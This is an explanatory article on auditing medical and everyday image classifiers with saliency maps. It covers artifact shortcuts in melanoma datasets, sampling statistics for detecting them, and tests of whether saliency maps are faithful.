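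The human-aligned cases impressed the dermatologist, who remarked that "obviously it does a pretty good job". They included malignant lesions that the classifier had identified from the lesion itself. In the context-dependent cases, the salient region also covered skin around the lesion. The dermatologist found this interesting, because cancer cells can lie beyond the visible edge of a lesion, and perhaps the classifier was detecting "really subtle changes that we are not picking up". In the sufficient-subset cases, the dermatologist agreed with the predictions but was somewhat concerned that the classifier had not used some parts of the lesions that contained signs of cancer.

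The dermatologist's verdict changed with the sufficient-context and distractor cases, where the saliency fell on skin far from the lesion or on artifacts, which are objects or marks in the image unrelated to the disease. The dermatologist tolerated a few of these cases but, after seeing how many there were, stopped trusting the classifier even on the cases that had looked good and said, "I would discard the model." MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* also attributes the rejection to too many predictions relying on artifacts instead of lesions.

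The dermatologist was deciding whether to use the model at all, and that depended on how often the problem occurred. A single saliency map that highlights a sticker might be a fluke or a fault of the saliency method, but dozens suggest that the model regularly relies on stickers. Showing the cases together made this pattern visible.

However, the rule of five superpixels may have produced some of what the dermatologist saw. If a lesion fills only two superpixels, at least three of the five must lie on the surrounding skin, so the image will tend to look context dependent whatever the classifier used. If a lesion spans twenty superpixels, five can't cover much of it, and the image may look like a sufficient subset. Boggust and colleagues warn that cut-offs which fix the size of the salient region make the scores vary with the size of the annotation. The classifier's apparent reliance on surrounding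 skin could therefore reflect small lesions and large superpixels. Rerunning the classifier with the skin hidden would have tested whether the skin affected its predictions.

### Artifacts in skin-lesion images

Boggust and colleagues show an example from the melanoma data in which the classifier predicted "benign" from artifacts that occurred only in benign images. They don't identify the artifacts, but the coloured patches in many benign images from the ISIC archive fit the description. Each patch is an oval colour-calibration chart next to the lesion. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reported patches in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) counted them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant images.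 A classifier trained on this archive can learn that a patch means "benign", since the archive has no counterexamples.

Rieger and colleagues trained one network on all their training images and another only on images without patches. Both had an AUC of 0.93 on the full test set. On test images without patches, the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88. These scores were too similar to reveal which network had learned to use the patches. Grad-CAM maps revealed it, because the network trained on all the images had high saliency on the patches.

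Nauta and colleagues measured the effect with an intervention test, in which they changed images and checked how the predictions changed. They trained a similar network, then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out any where the patch would have covered part of the lesion. The network recognised 88.6% of the malignant lesions before the change and 19.1% after it. Filling the same area with artificial skin had no comparable effect, so the patches themselves caused the drop.

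They also did the reverse and painted artificial skin over the patches in benign images. This changed 21.1% of the predictions to "malignant". Most of the others stayed benign, so the network had also learned something else about benign lesions. A classifier can rely on both a shortcut and valid evidence, and a saliency map that highlights a patch doesn't show whether the prediction would change if the patch were removed.

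The patches also distorted the accuracy figures. The network correctly classified 75.0% of all benign test images, but the rate was 99.9% for those with a patch and 53.7% for those without. The shortcut doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rates were still 99.9% and 58.6% after Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches in the training images and retrained the network. They suggest that the images with patches may show lesions that are more clearly benign. Pasting a patch into images of malignant lesions still lowered the share that the retrained network recognised from 83.9% to 51.2%, possibly because its training images had no visible patches.

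Newer models are vulnerable too. *S²COPE* (2026) tested a classifier that first describes an image using concepts such as "green circular patch" and then predicts the diagnosis from them. Adding a patch to malignant images that the classifier had labeled correctly made it misclassify 74.9% of them. The rate fell to 59.9% after the researchers used the concepts to remove images with artifacts from the training data.

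These collections contain other artifacts besides patches. Nauta and colleagues note that ruler markings occur more often beside malignant lesions, which could teach a classifier the opposite rule, that a ruler means cancer. In a small number of their images, painting over ruler markings lowered the estimated probability of malignancy. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) deals with dark corners, which are awkward to crop away because the crop can remove part of a lesion that isn't centred. *ICON decomposition* (2026) found the outline of a microscope lens in 795 of the 25,331 training images from ISIC's 2019 challenge. A lesion outline can only show that the saliency fell outside the lesion, so someone has to look at the image to see which artifact, if any, it fell on.

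### How much weight the session can bear

These studies make the dermatologist's suspicion plausible, but they don't confirm it for this classifier. The published counts of patches come from the larger ISIC archive, and Boggust and colleagues describe their images as the 2016 challenge set in one place but cite papers on 2018 collections in another. It is therefore hard to know how common artifacts were in the images the dermatologist saw. Boggust and colleagues don't report how many images fell into each pattern, although the number of bad cases is what changed the dermatologist's mind. They also don't report testing whether the predictions changed when the artifacts were removed.

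The session had one participant, and the people who ran it had built the tool. They chose the initial examples and had demonstrated an early version of it on a melanoma classifier in 2020, so they may have already known what the patterns would show. Another dermatologist might have reacted differently. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who diagnosed the same lesion chose quite different features to justify their diagnoses (the mean Dice coefficient for overlap was 0.28).

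The classifier may also have been unusually easy to reject. It was trained from scratch with only four passes through the data, which is a short training run. Its learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, was 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for its training algorithm. A clinic would probably be choosing among better classifiers. Like the students in the husky experiment, the dermatologist saw only one classifier, so the session can't show whether Shared Interest helps experts tell good classifiers from bad ones.

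A stronger test would use classifiers that researchers have deliberately trained to rely on an artifact to different degrees. *ICON decomposition* trains ten such classifiers by inserting an artificial microscope-lens outline into different shares of one class's images. If dermatologists used Shared Interest on a similar series without knowing which classifier was which, the results would show whether they reject the ones that rely most on the artifact.

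Boggust and colleagues also suggest that a dermatologist who looked at randomly selected images might have missed the problem and wouldn't have known how common it was. Nobody reviewed the same classifier with a random selection, so this is untested. It is also hard to reconcile with the verdict, because if artifacts drove enough predictions to justify discarding the classifier, a random sample of moderate size would probably have included several. Sorting helps most when a shortcut is rare. A random sample is better for estimating how common a problem is, because a screen full of bad cases shows only that they exist unless the expert also knows how many images the tool searched.

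A larger audit of melanoma classifiers reached a more mixed conclusion. *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, reports that researchers there and at Stanford examined five classifiers. All five relied at least partly on features that dermatologists consider meaningful, such as darker pigmentation and a greater number of colours. Some of their errors were ones a cautious dermatologist might also have made. A classifier that sometimes uses artifacts may therefore also use medical features, and whether to discard it depends on how much each contributes.

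### Later uses of the scores

Later researchers have taken up the three scores more readily than the eight patterns, and their results show how much the patterns depend on the saliency method. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) applied the scores to 100 everyday photographs, annotated with the parts people had considered important. They compared four networks using Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that scores whole regions. Swin Transformer had the highest mean IoU with Grad-CAM, 0.264, and the lowest with XRAI, 0.079. An expert looking for the network that agreed best with people would therefore have chosen Swin Transformer using Grad-CAM but ranked it last using XRAI. The study is small, and Morrison and colleagues call it preliminary, but the difference is large.

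*Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a study of drowning diagnoses from post-mortem CT scans, shows the same problem with coverage. It compared saliency maps from three networks with the annotations of four people. VGG16 had a median ground truth coverage of 0.90 and a saliency coverage of 0.37, while InResV2 had 1.00 and 0.14. Shared Interest would class a correct prediction with such scores as context dependent, which suggests that the network uses the surroundings. But the study describes InResV2's maps as coarse, and a coarse map will extend beyond the annotation even if the network used nothing there. The choice of annotator also affected the scores. The median IoU for the third network, AlexNet, ranged from 0.42 to 0.52 across annotators.

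Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia examined these choices systematically in *Unpacking the Evaluators* (November 2026). They derived four kinds of annotation (regions, boundaries, boxes and points) from the same outlines and scored saliency maps against them with five types of measure, both with and without a cut-off. The results depended on the combination, and some measures and some types of map were much more sensitive to the cut-off than others. Because Shared Interest lets the user decide what counts as "high" and "low", an expert should check whether the same images stay in the sufficient-context group when the cut-off or the saliency method changes. Images that move in and out of the group are weak evidence about the classifier.

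*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) measures the overlap between saliency maps and annotations on every annotated image that truly shows a finding, whether or not the classifier detected it. This is reasonable for comparing how well different training methods locate findings. But the average combines correct and incorrect predictions, so a reader can't tell how many of the correct ones relied on areas outside the annotation.

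### The need for annotations

Shared Interest works only on annotated images, and hospitals' own images rarely have annotations. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that annotating is worth the effort when the stakes are high. They suggest annotating a few images for general exploration and an entire dataset before deploying a model for a critical task.

They also built a version in which the user brushes over part of an image and the program lists the classes whose saliency maps best match the brushed area. On a photograph of a person with a dog, brushing the person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet", and brushing a stone wall returned "cliff". A dermatologist could brush over a coloured patch to see whether it matches the saliency map for "benign" better than the one for "malignant". This needs no outlines drawn in advance, but the user must already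 suspect the patch.

Existing annotations may also record the wrong thing. Boggust and colleagues point out that an outline normally marks the labelled object, while a person may need less, such as only a dog's face, or more, such as the ice rink that identifies a small black disc as a hockey puck. Annotations can also contain mistakes. In another of their case studies, a machine-learning researcher used Shared Interest on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about the beer's appearance. Some of the sufficient-context cases, the same pattern that led the dermatologist to reject a classifier, had incomplete or incorrect annotations, which the researcher had never noticed when reading the reviews unsorted.

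## Why a random sample of cases can miss a shortcut

An expert may inspect saliency maps to find a first suspicious case, to recognise a pattern, or to estimate how common the pattern is, and a set of images that suits one of these tasks can be useless for another. One map that highlights a ruler is enough to raise a question about the classifier. Recognising a pattern takes several maps, as it did for the dermatologist who rejected the melanoma classifier. To estimate how many future patients a shortcut would affect, the expert has to count how often it appears in images that resemble those patients' images.

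### The chance of seeing a shortcut

Suppose an expert looks at $n$ randomly chosen images, and each has a chance $q$ of making the expert suspicious. The chance that none of them does is $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of at least one suspicious case is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The value of $q$ is lower than the artifact's prevalence. The image has to contain the artifact, the saliency map has to highlight it, and the expert has to notice:

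$$q = \text{prevalence} \times P(\text{map shows it}) \times P(\text{expert notices it})$$

The second factor applies only to images with the artifact, and the third only to maps that highlight it. On images without the artifact, the classifier has to use something else. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that the maps of these images can look valid even though the classifier relies on the artifact whenever it is present.

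In an invented example, 5% of a clinic's images contain a ruler that the classifier uses as a shortcut. The saliency map highlights the ruler in 60% of these images, and the expert notices it in 80% of the maps that highlight it. The probability that a randomly chosen case reveals the shortcut to the expert is then $q = 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.024$, which gives the following chances.

| Random images | At least one suspicious case | At least three |
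|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52% | 3.5% |
| 60 | 77% | 17% |
| 120 | 95% | 55% |
| 260 | 99.8% | 95% |

With 30 images, there is an 84% chance that the expert sees one suspicious case or none. A single case is easy to dismiss as a fault of the saliency method, so the expert will probably approve the classifier. The expert would need to see about 260 images to have a 95% chance of finding three suspicious cases, and few clinicians will look at that many.

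A random sample is much more likely to reveal a common artifact. For example, the coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues counted were in 46% of the benign images. If the map and the expert were as reliable as in the invented example, a random sample of 30 benign images would include at least three suspicious cases 98% of the time.

### What a clean sample proves

If an expert looks at $n$ random images and finds nothing suspicious, the true rate may still be above zero. Statisticians usually quote the highest rate that would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. That rate solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and for small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so

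$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if 60 randomly sampled images show no sign of a shortcut, it could still plausibly affect up to about 5% of images. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 images with no sign of it.

The limit applies to $q$, the rate of cases in which the expert would notice the artifact, not to the rate of the artifact itself. If the maps and the expert together reveal only 48% of the images with a ruler, as in the invented example, finding no artifacts in 60 images is still compatible with rulers in about 10% of the collection.

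### Images that come in groups

The formulas above assume that each image is a separate draw from the whole collection. But medical images often come in batches, and an artifact may appear only in images from one hospital, device or photographer. Delzer and Bender use a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue in which one hospital's slides are pinkish and another's are more purple. If cancer were more common at one hospital, a classifier could use the colour as a shortcut, as with pneumonia at Mount Sinai.

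Suppose that the rulers in the invented example all come from one of 20 equally large hospitals, where every image has one. The prevalence is still 5%, so if the expert draws 30 images at random from the whole collection, the chance of noticing a ruler remains 52%. But if a colleague supplies ten images from each of three randomly chosen hospitals, the chance is at most 3/20, or 15%, because the expert can notice a ruler only if the hospital with the rulers is among the three. Even 60 images without rulers from those three hospitals would not show whether images from the other 17 have them.

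Hand-picked images are even worse than a random sample because a developer who wants to illustrate a classifier tends to choose clear photographs and tidy maps. This lowers $q$ by an unknown amount, so neither formula applies. Boggust and colleagues developed Shared Interest partly because analysts who can't look at every map tend to look at a few that they cherry-picked or happened to find.

In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured how badly such generalisations can fail for text classifiers. In one film review, the word "memorable" pushed a classifier strongly towards "positive", with a SHAP score of 0.48. Across the whole collection, only 3.1% of words at least as positive as "memorable" had scores at least that high, so a reader who generalised from this one review would usually be wrong. Zhou and colleagues then compared conclusions drawn from 1, 10 and 30 explanations. Conclusions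 from a single explanation were unreliable however they chose it, and with ten, only one of the combinations they tried gave a rule that held more than 80% of the time. These figures are for words and don't carry over to saliency maps, but a dermatologist who generalises from one well-placed map is making the same kind of inference.

### Choosing images on purpose

Since the expert's time is limited, the alternative to reviewing more images is choosing them more carefully. Methods for choosing images differ in what they require and which shortcuts they miss.

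Sorting images by saliency coverage and checking those with the lowest coverage first can make a shortcut easier to find. Suppose a collection of 1,000 images follows the invented rates, so that 50 contain a ruler and 30 of those have a map that highlights it. If all 30 are among the 100 images with the lowest coverage, an expert who looks at 30 of those 100 can expect to notice about seven rulers and has a 99% chance of noticing at least three. With a random sample of 30 from the whole collection, the chance of noticing at least three is 3.5%. Sorting requires an annotation for every image, and it doesn't help find shortcuts that lie inside the annotation or that no map shows. Images of small lesions, which score low by chance, can also take up many of the first places in the list.

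The expert can also stratify the sample by dividing the images into groups and drawing some from each. With three images from each of the 20 hospitals, the chance of noticing at least one ruler is 86%. This requires a record of where each image came from, but no annotations. It doesn't help with an artifact unrelated to any recorded attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for shortcuts linked to known sensitive attributes and leaves unknown ones to slice discovery, a family of methods that search a dataset for unlabelled groups.

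Strata can also be based on outcomes, such as missed melanomas, false alarms and correct predictions. If 10% of the lesions are malignant and the classifier misses a fifth of those, missed melanomas make up 2% of the collection, and a random sample of 30 images has a 55% chance of including none. Deliberately drawing ten missed melanomas ensures that the sample includes them. Correct predictions also need their own share of the sample, since the classifier can use a shortcut and still be right.

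Some strata are too small to give a useful error rate. Delzer and Bender built training collections in which an unwanted feature almost always accompanied one label. The images that broke this pattern, which show whether a classifier depends on the feature, numbered eight in the training set and two in the validation set. An error rate measured on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

**Submodular pick.** Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this method together with LIME. The user sets a budget, which is the number of explanations they are willing to look at, and the software picks a varied set of that size. It starts from a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature, where the entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of case $i$. A feature's overall importance is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. The coverage of a set of cases $V$ is the total importance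 of all features that appear in at least one of them:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\,[\,\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\,]\; I_j$$

Finding the best possible set is impractical for large collections, so the software adds one case at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. The resulting set is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Submodular pick counts each feature only once, so after the first image that shows a lesion, another that shows only a lesion adds nothing. An image with a ruler does add something, even if rulers are rare, so the method is good at finding a first suspicious case. But a second ruler adds nothing, so the method gives the expert no reason to look at another one, and the expert may never learn that rulers are a pattern.

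The larger obstacle is that each column must represent the same feature in every row. The word "host" is the same feature in every document, but the third superpixel of one photograph does not correspond to the third superpixel of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing superpixels by properties such as their colours, but leave this to future work. They tested submodular pick only on text. In the crowd-worker experiment, people chose the better classifier more often with submodular pick than with randomly picked documents. Zhou and colleagues found that submodular pick showed a wider variety of words but under-represented common ones, which generally made conclusions drawn from its selection less accurate.

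**Clustering the maps.** Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, grouped similar saliency maps so that a person could look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, needs no annotations. It computes a map for every image, using a technique that passes the class score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. It then shrinks the maps to a common small size and measures how similar each pair is. One common measure for maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

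$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarities form a matrix $S$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, then $I - D^{-1}S$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group of maps that has no similarity to the others. Real groups overlap a little, so the eigenvalues are small instead of zero, and a jump after the fourth one suggests four groups.

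Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Of the four groups of maps they found for "horse", one highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this text. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

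The researchers' result for aeroplanes is a stronger argument for clustering than this famous example. Ten random horse photographs would include a source tag 89% of the time, and the researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual maps. The aeroplane result came from a second classifier, a deep network that accepted only square images, so software had padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes without spotting this, and found it only after clustering. When they later changed the padding, it had a strong effect on the network's output. They had probably seen the saliency at the border without realising that it mattered. Rarity is an unlikely explanation, since any photograph that isn't square needs padding. In the formula for $q$, the chance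 of noticing was the low factor, and a larger random sample helps little when that chance is close to zero.

Clustering works on the position of the saliency, so it can split one shortcut into several groups. The source tag fell into two groups, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) tested this with handwritten digits placed in one of four corners, and the maps grouped mainly by corner instead of by digit. Rulers can lie anywhere in a photograph of a mole, so their maps might never form a group. Delzer and Bender found that the method also struggled when the unwanted feature was complex, such as a person's gender, or when very few images broke the rule. Someone still has to look at each group and decide whether it is a problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*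 (2025) objects that clustering has no statistical test for the dataset as a whole, so an expert can't tell from the groups alone whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

**Counterfactual frequency tables.** Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by naming each region. Software divides every image into named segments, such as "grass" or "watermark", then edits one segment at a time by blurring it, recolouring it or painting something plausible over it. The table lists how often editing a segment with each name changed the predicted class, so it shows effects on predictions instead of relying on a saliency map.

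In their main test, Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horse photographs in a collection of horses and zebras, which was 5% of all images. The classifier they trained on this collection was about 95% accurate. Removing the watermark changed the prediction in 1.2% of all images. Even an expert who could recognise every one of these cases would find none in a random sample of 30 images 70% of the time. When the segments were ranked by the share of all images whose prediction changed, the watermark came last of the seven listed, far below trees (5.3%) and grass (4.6%), which appear in many more photographs. Hinns and Martens therefore also divided the number of changed predictions for each segment by the number of images in which the software had detected it. The watermark then came first, at 24.5%.

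Watermarks ranked first, but banners followed at 23.8% and rocks at 21.7%, so a person who didn't already suspect watermarks would have had little reason to single them out. In another version, with watermarks in all four corners, 29.6% of the changes came from the bottom left, 25.9% from the top left and 22.2% from each corner on the right. Hinns and Martens see a possible slight preference for the left, but the percentages match counts of 8, 7, 6 and 6, so the left may lead by only three images.

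Making the tables requires software that can identify the relevant objects and remove them cleanly. One of the segmentation models in the study recognises 133 kinds of everyday object but not watermarks, so the researchers had to add a second model and prompt it to find them. A dermatologist would need a model that recognises rulers, gel bubbles and ink. The painting software sometimes damaged other parts of the image. When it was used to replace water with grass, it also altered the faces of people in a boat. The tables also record nothing for an image in which no single edit changes the predicted class, even if the artifact had greatly raised the probability of that class.

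**Segment Attribution Tables.** A year later, Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, combined named segments with ordinary saliency maps. For each segment $i$ with $Z_i$ pixels, they compute the mean saliency

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{segment } i} A_{x,y}$$

where $A_{x,y}$ is the map's value at a pixel. Dividing this by the mean of the whole map would give the segment's enrichment. They then average over all images by name, or rank the segments within each image and average the ranks. A watermark counts as a watermark whichever corner it is in, and nobody has to edit any images.

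Hinns and Martens tested the tables on horses and zebras again, this time training a series of networks on collections in which different shares of the zebra photographs had a watermark in a random corner. The watermark clearly stood out in the table once about 15% of the training zebras carried one. They also compared each network's accuracy on the same test images with and without watermarks, but the difference stayed small until the share exceeded 25%. At 25% it was 3.6 percentage points, while the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 among twelve segments. At the highest shares the difference reached 50 points, because the network called every watermarked image a zebra and every other image a horse.

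This is good evidence that the tables can reveal a classifier's reliance on an artifact before it shows up in accuracy. It doesn't test whether they would reveal a rare artifact in the inspected images, because the researchers computed the tables on a test set in which every image had a watermark. They had also included "watermark" in the list of twelve segments, so the software was already set up to look for it.

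They also tried a more natural case, using photographs of actions in which every climber in the training set is on a rock wall and every diver is under water. They compared a network trained on these images with one whose training set included some climbers and divers in other places. The second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock and water. Even so, the person was the most influential segment in only one of six comparisons (two networks and three actions).

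Averaging saliency across images can also hide rare artifacts. Hinns and Martens offer two averages, one over only the images that contain a segment and one over all images, with zero where the segment is absent. In one of their examples, the watermark had a mean saliency of 0.0135 by the first method and hooves had 0.0013. If only 5% of images had a watermark and all of them had hooves, the second method would put the watermark at 0.0007, below the hooves. An expert looking for rare artifacts should use the first method and check how many images went into each average.

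**Searching from a known case.** Once an expert has found a few images with an artifact, software can look for more. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, take the internal activations of a network, which are the numbers that one of its layers computes for an image, and find the direction $h$ in which images with the artifact differ from images without it. Every other image $x$ gets a score

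$$s(x) = h^{\top} a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is its list of activations. The expert checks the highest-scoring images, corrects any mistakes, and the software recalculates the direction. This can also work for artifacts with no definite location, such as a slight colour shift from a particular scanner. It turns a first suspicious case into a pattern quickly, but it needs that first case, and the direction may mix the artifact with something valid. Pahde and colleagues give the example of colour patterns in lesions, which a network may represent together with natural variation in skin tone.

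### Counting what sorting finds

In the sorted example, the expert would find a ruler in about 24% of the inspected maps, although the rate in the whole collection is 2.4%. An expert who mistook 24% for the overall rate would overestimate the problem tenfold and might reject a classifier that is better than the alternatives. The expert can use sorting to find the pattern but needs a random or weighted sample to estimate how common it is.

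The two tasks can share the same images. In an invented example, an expert divides a collection into the 10% of images with the lowest saliency coverage and the remaining 90%, then inspects 60 random images from each part.

| Part of the collection | Share | Inspected | Suspicious | Rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest saliency coverage | 10% | 60 | 15 | 25% | 2.5% |
| All other images | 90% | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
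| Whole collection | 100% | 120 | 16 | | 4.0% |

Simply dividing 16 by 120 would give 13%, because the low-scoring images make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the collection. The correct estimate weights each part by its share. If part $h$ has share $W_h$ and the expert finds $x_h$ suspicious cases among $n_h$ images, the estimated rate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

which is 4.0% here. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the single case among the high-scoring images, which stands for 1.5% of the collection. Had the expert found none there, the rule of three would still allow a rate of 5% in that part, or 4.5% of the whole collection. An expert who skips the images with good overlap scores therefore can't put a useful upper limit on the problem.

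A simple random sample of 120 images would contain about five suspicious cases instead of 16, and its standard error would be slightly larger, at 1.8 points. The stratified sample therefore makes the pattern easier to see and estimates its frequency at least as precisely, provided that the expert draws images at random within each part and keeps track of each part's share of the full set.

Even a correct estimate describes only the collection it came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a dataset never matches the real world exactly, and the annotated part of a dataset may match it less well. For their everyday photographs, Boggust and colleagues could use only the ImageNet images that come with boxes. In another experiment with their 2025 tables, Hinns and Martens chose 100 photographs per class and discarded any that were mislabelled, ambiguous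 or dominated by another object. That makes the tables easier to read, but the discarded photographs may be the ones in which a classifier is most likely to use something other than the labelled object.

Weighting can correct for some of this. Suppose that 90% of the annotated images come from hospital A, where 1% of cases are suspicious, and 10% from hospital B, where 20% are. The rate among the annotated images is 2.9%. If half of a clinic's patients resemble hospital A's and half resemble hospital B's, the clinic should weight the two hospitals equally, which gives 10.5%. This works only if the annotated images from each hospital are typical of that hospital. If none come from hospital B, no choice of weights will reveal the problem, and the clinic has to annotate some of its own images.

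## What a low overlap score can mean

A low overlap score has at least three possible explanations. The classifier may have relied on a shortcut outside the annotation, the saliency map may not accurately show what the classifier used, or the annotation may leave out valid evidence that the classifier used. The score can be the same in all three cases, but only a shortcut is a reason to distrust the classifier.

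### Did the networks differ, or only their maps?

This problem arose in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a study of drowning diagnoses. Four radiological technologists annotated 150 CT images from 25 people who had drowned. The table gives the three networks' median IoU before and after the researchers applied Otsu's cut-off. The "highest possible" columns are rough calculations from the study's median coverage scores.

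| Network | AUC | IoU, original map | Highest possible | IoU, Otsu's cut-off | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| InResV2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

On the original maps, the better the network classified, the lower its IoU. The researchers suspect that the larger networks overfit, learning peculiarities of a small training set.

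The size of the salient regions explains these scores at least as well. Dividing ground truth coverage by saliency coverage gives the size of the salient region relative to the annotation, which was about 1 for AlexNet, 2.4 for VGG16 and 7 for InResV2. A region seven times as large as the annotation can have an IoU of at most 1/7, or 0.14. InResV2 reached that maximum because its region covered the whole annotation.

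Otsu's method shrank the salient regions, and AlexNet fell from first place to second because its region now covered only a fifth of the annotation. The share of the salient region inside the annotation still differed, at 80% for AlexNet, 62% for VGG16 and only 19% for InResV2, so InResV2 may really have used more of the surroundings. But all the maps came from Score-CAM, which, like the related Grad-CAM, depends on the grid in a network's last layers, and this grid can be coarser in one network than in another. The researchers didn't hide parts of the scans to see whether the predictions changed, so we can't tell from their scores whether the networks differed or only their maps did.

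The same doubt applies to a comparison of lung CT classifiers. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three networks whose predicted probabilities had pairwise correlations of about 0.99. The correlations between their LIME maps were only 0.22 to 0.25, although all the maps used the same superpixels. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached the same diagnoses from different evidence. That is possible, but LIME works from randomly altered copies of the image, so two runs on the same network can also produce different maps. The study doesn't report how much repeated runs differed, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the networks.

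Grad-CAM's coarse grid also limits the score for small findings, even if the classifier used the right evidence. If the cells are 32 pixels wide and a nodule 16 pixels wide lies inside one of them, the nodule fills a quarter of the cell, so a salient region of one cell has an IoU of 0.25 at most. Coarse maps can also miss irrelevant features that the classifier may be using. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The same network's gradient maps, which are finer, also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the X-ray.

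### Does the map depend on what the classifier learned?

Faithfulness is how accurately a saliency map reports what the model used. Nobody has a list of what a deep network really used, so researchers test for consequences that a faithful map should have. The best-known test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes:

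1. Make a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The final network contains no information about the task. If its saliency map still looks like the original map, the original can't have depended much on what the network had learned, so the original map's overlap with an annotation is no evidence about the classifier.

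Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. Those maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. On a photograph of a mole, a map like this could highlight a ruler simply because the ruler has sharp edges.

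Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a less clear result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the map's values, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, were no longer related to those in the original map almost as soon as the randomisation began. Someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily have missed this.

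In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. Its Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as maps from a network trained on the correct labels might.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change completely when the network changes and still be wrong both times. A method that fails on some images may pass on others. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, plain gradients passed, and so did Guided Backpropagation, whose maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network but not for a random one.

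### Tests on medical images

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or pneumonia. They first measured how well the maps located the disease. They computed saliency coverage and ground truth coverage at every possible cut-off and took the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. For comparison, they also scored a network trained to locate the disease and a fixed map made by averaging all the annotations in the training and validation images.

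| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only the XRAI method did significantly better than a single map used for every patient. For two of the methods, maps from a network with random weights matched the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained network did.

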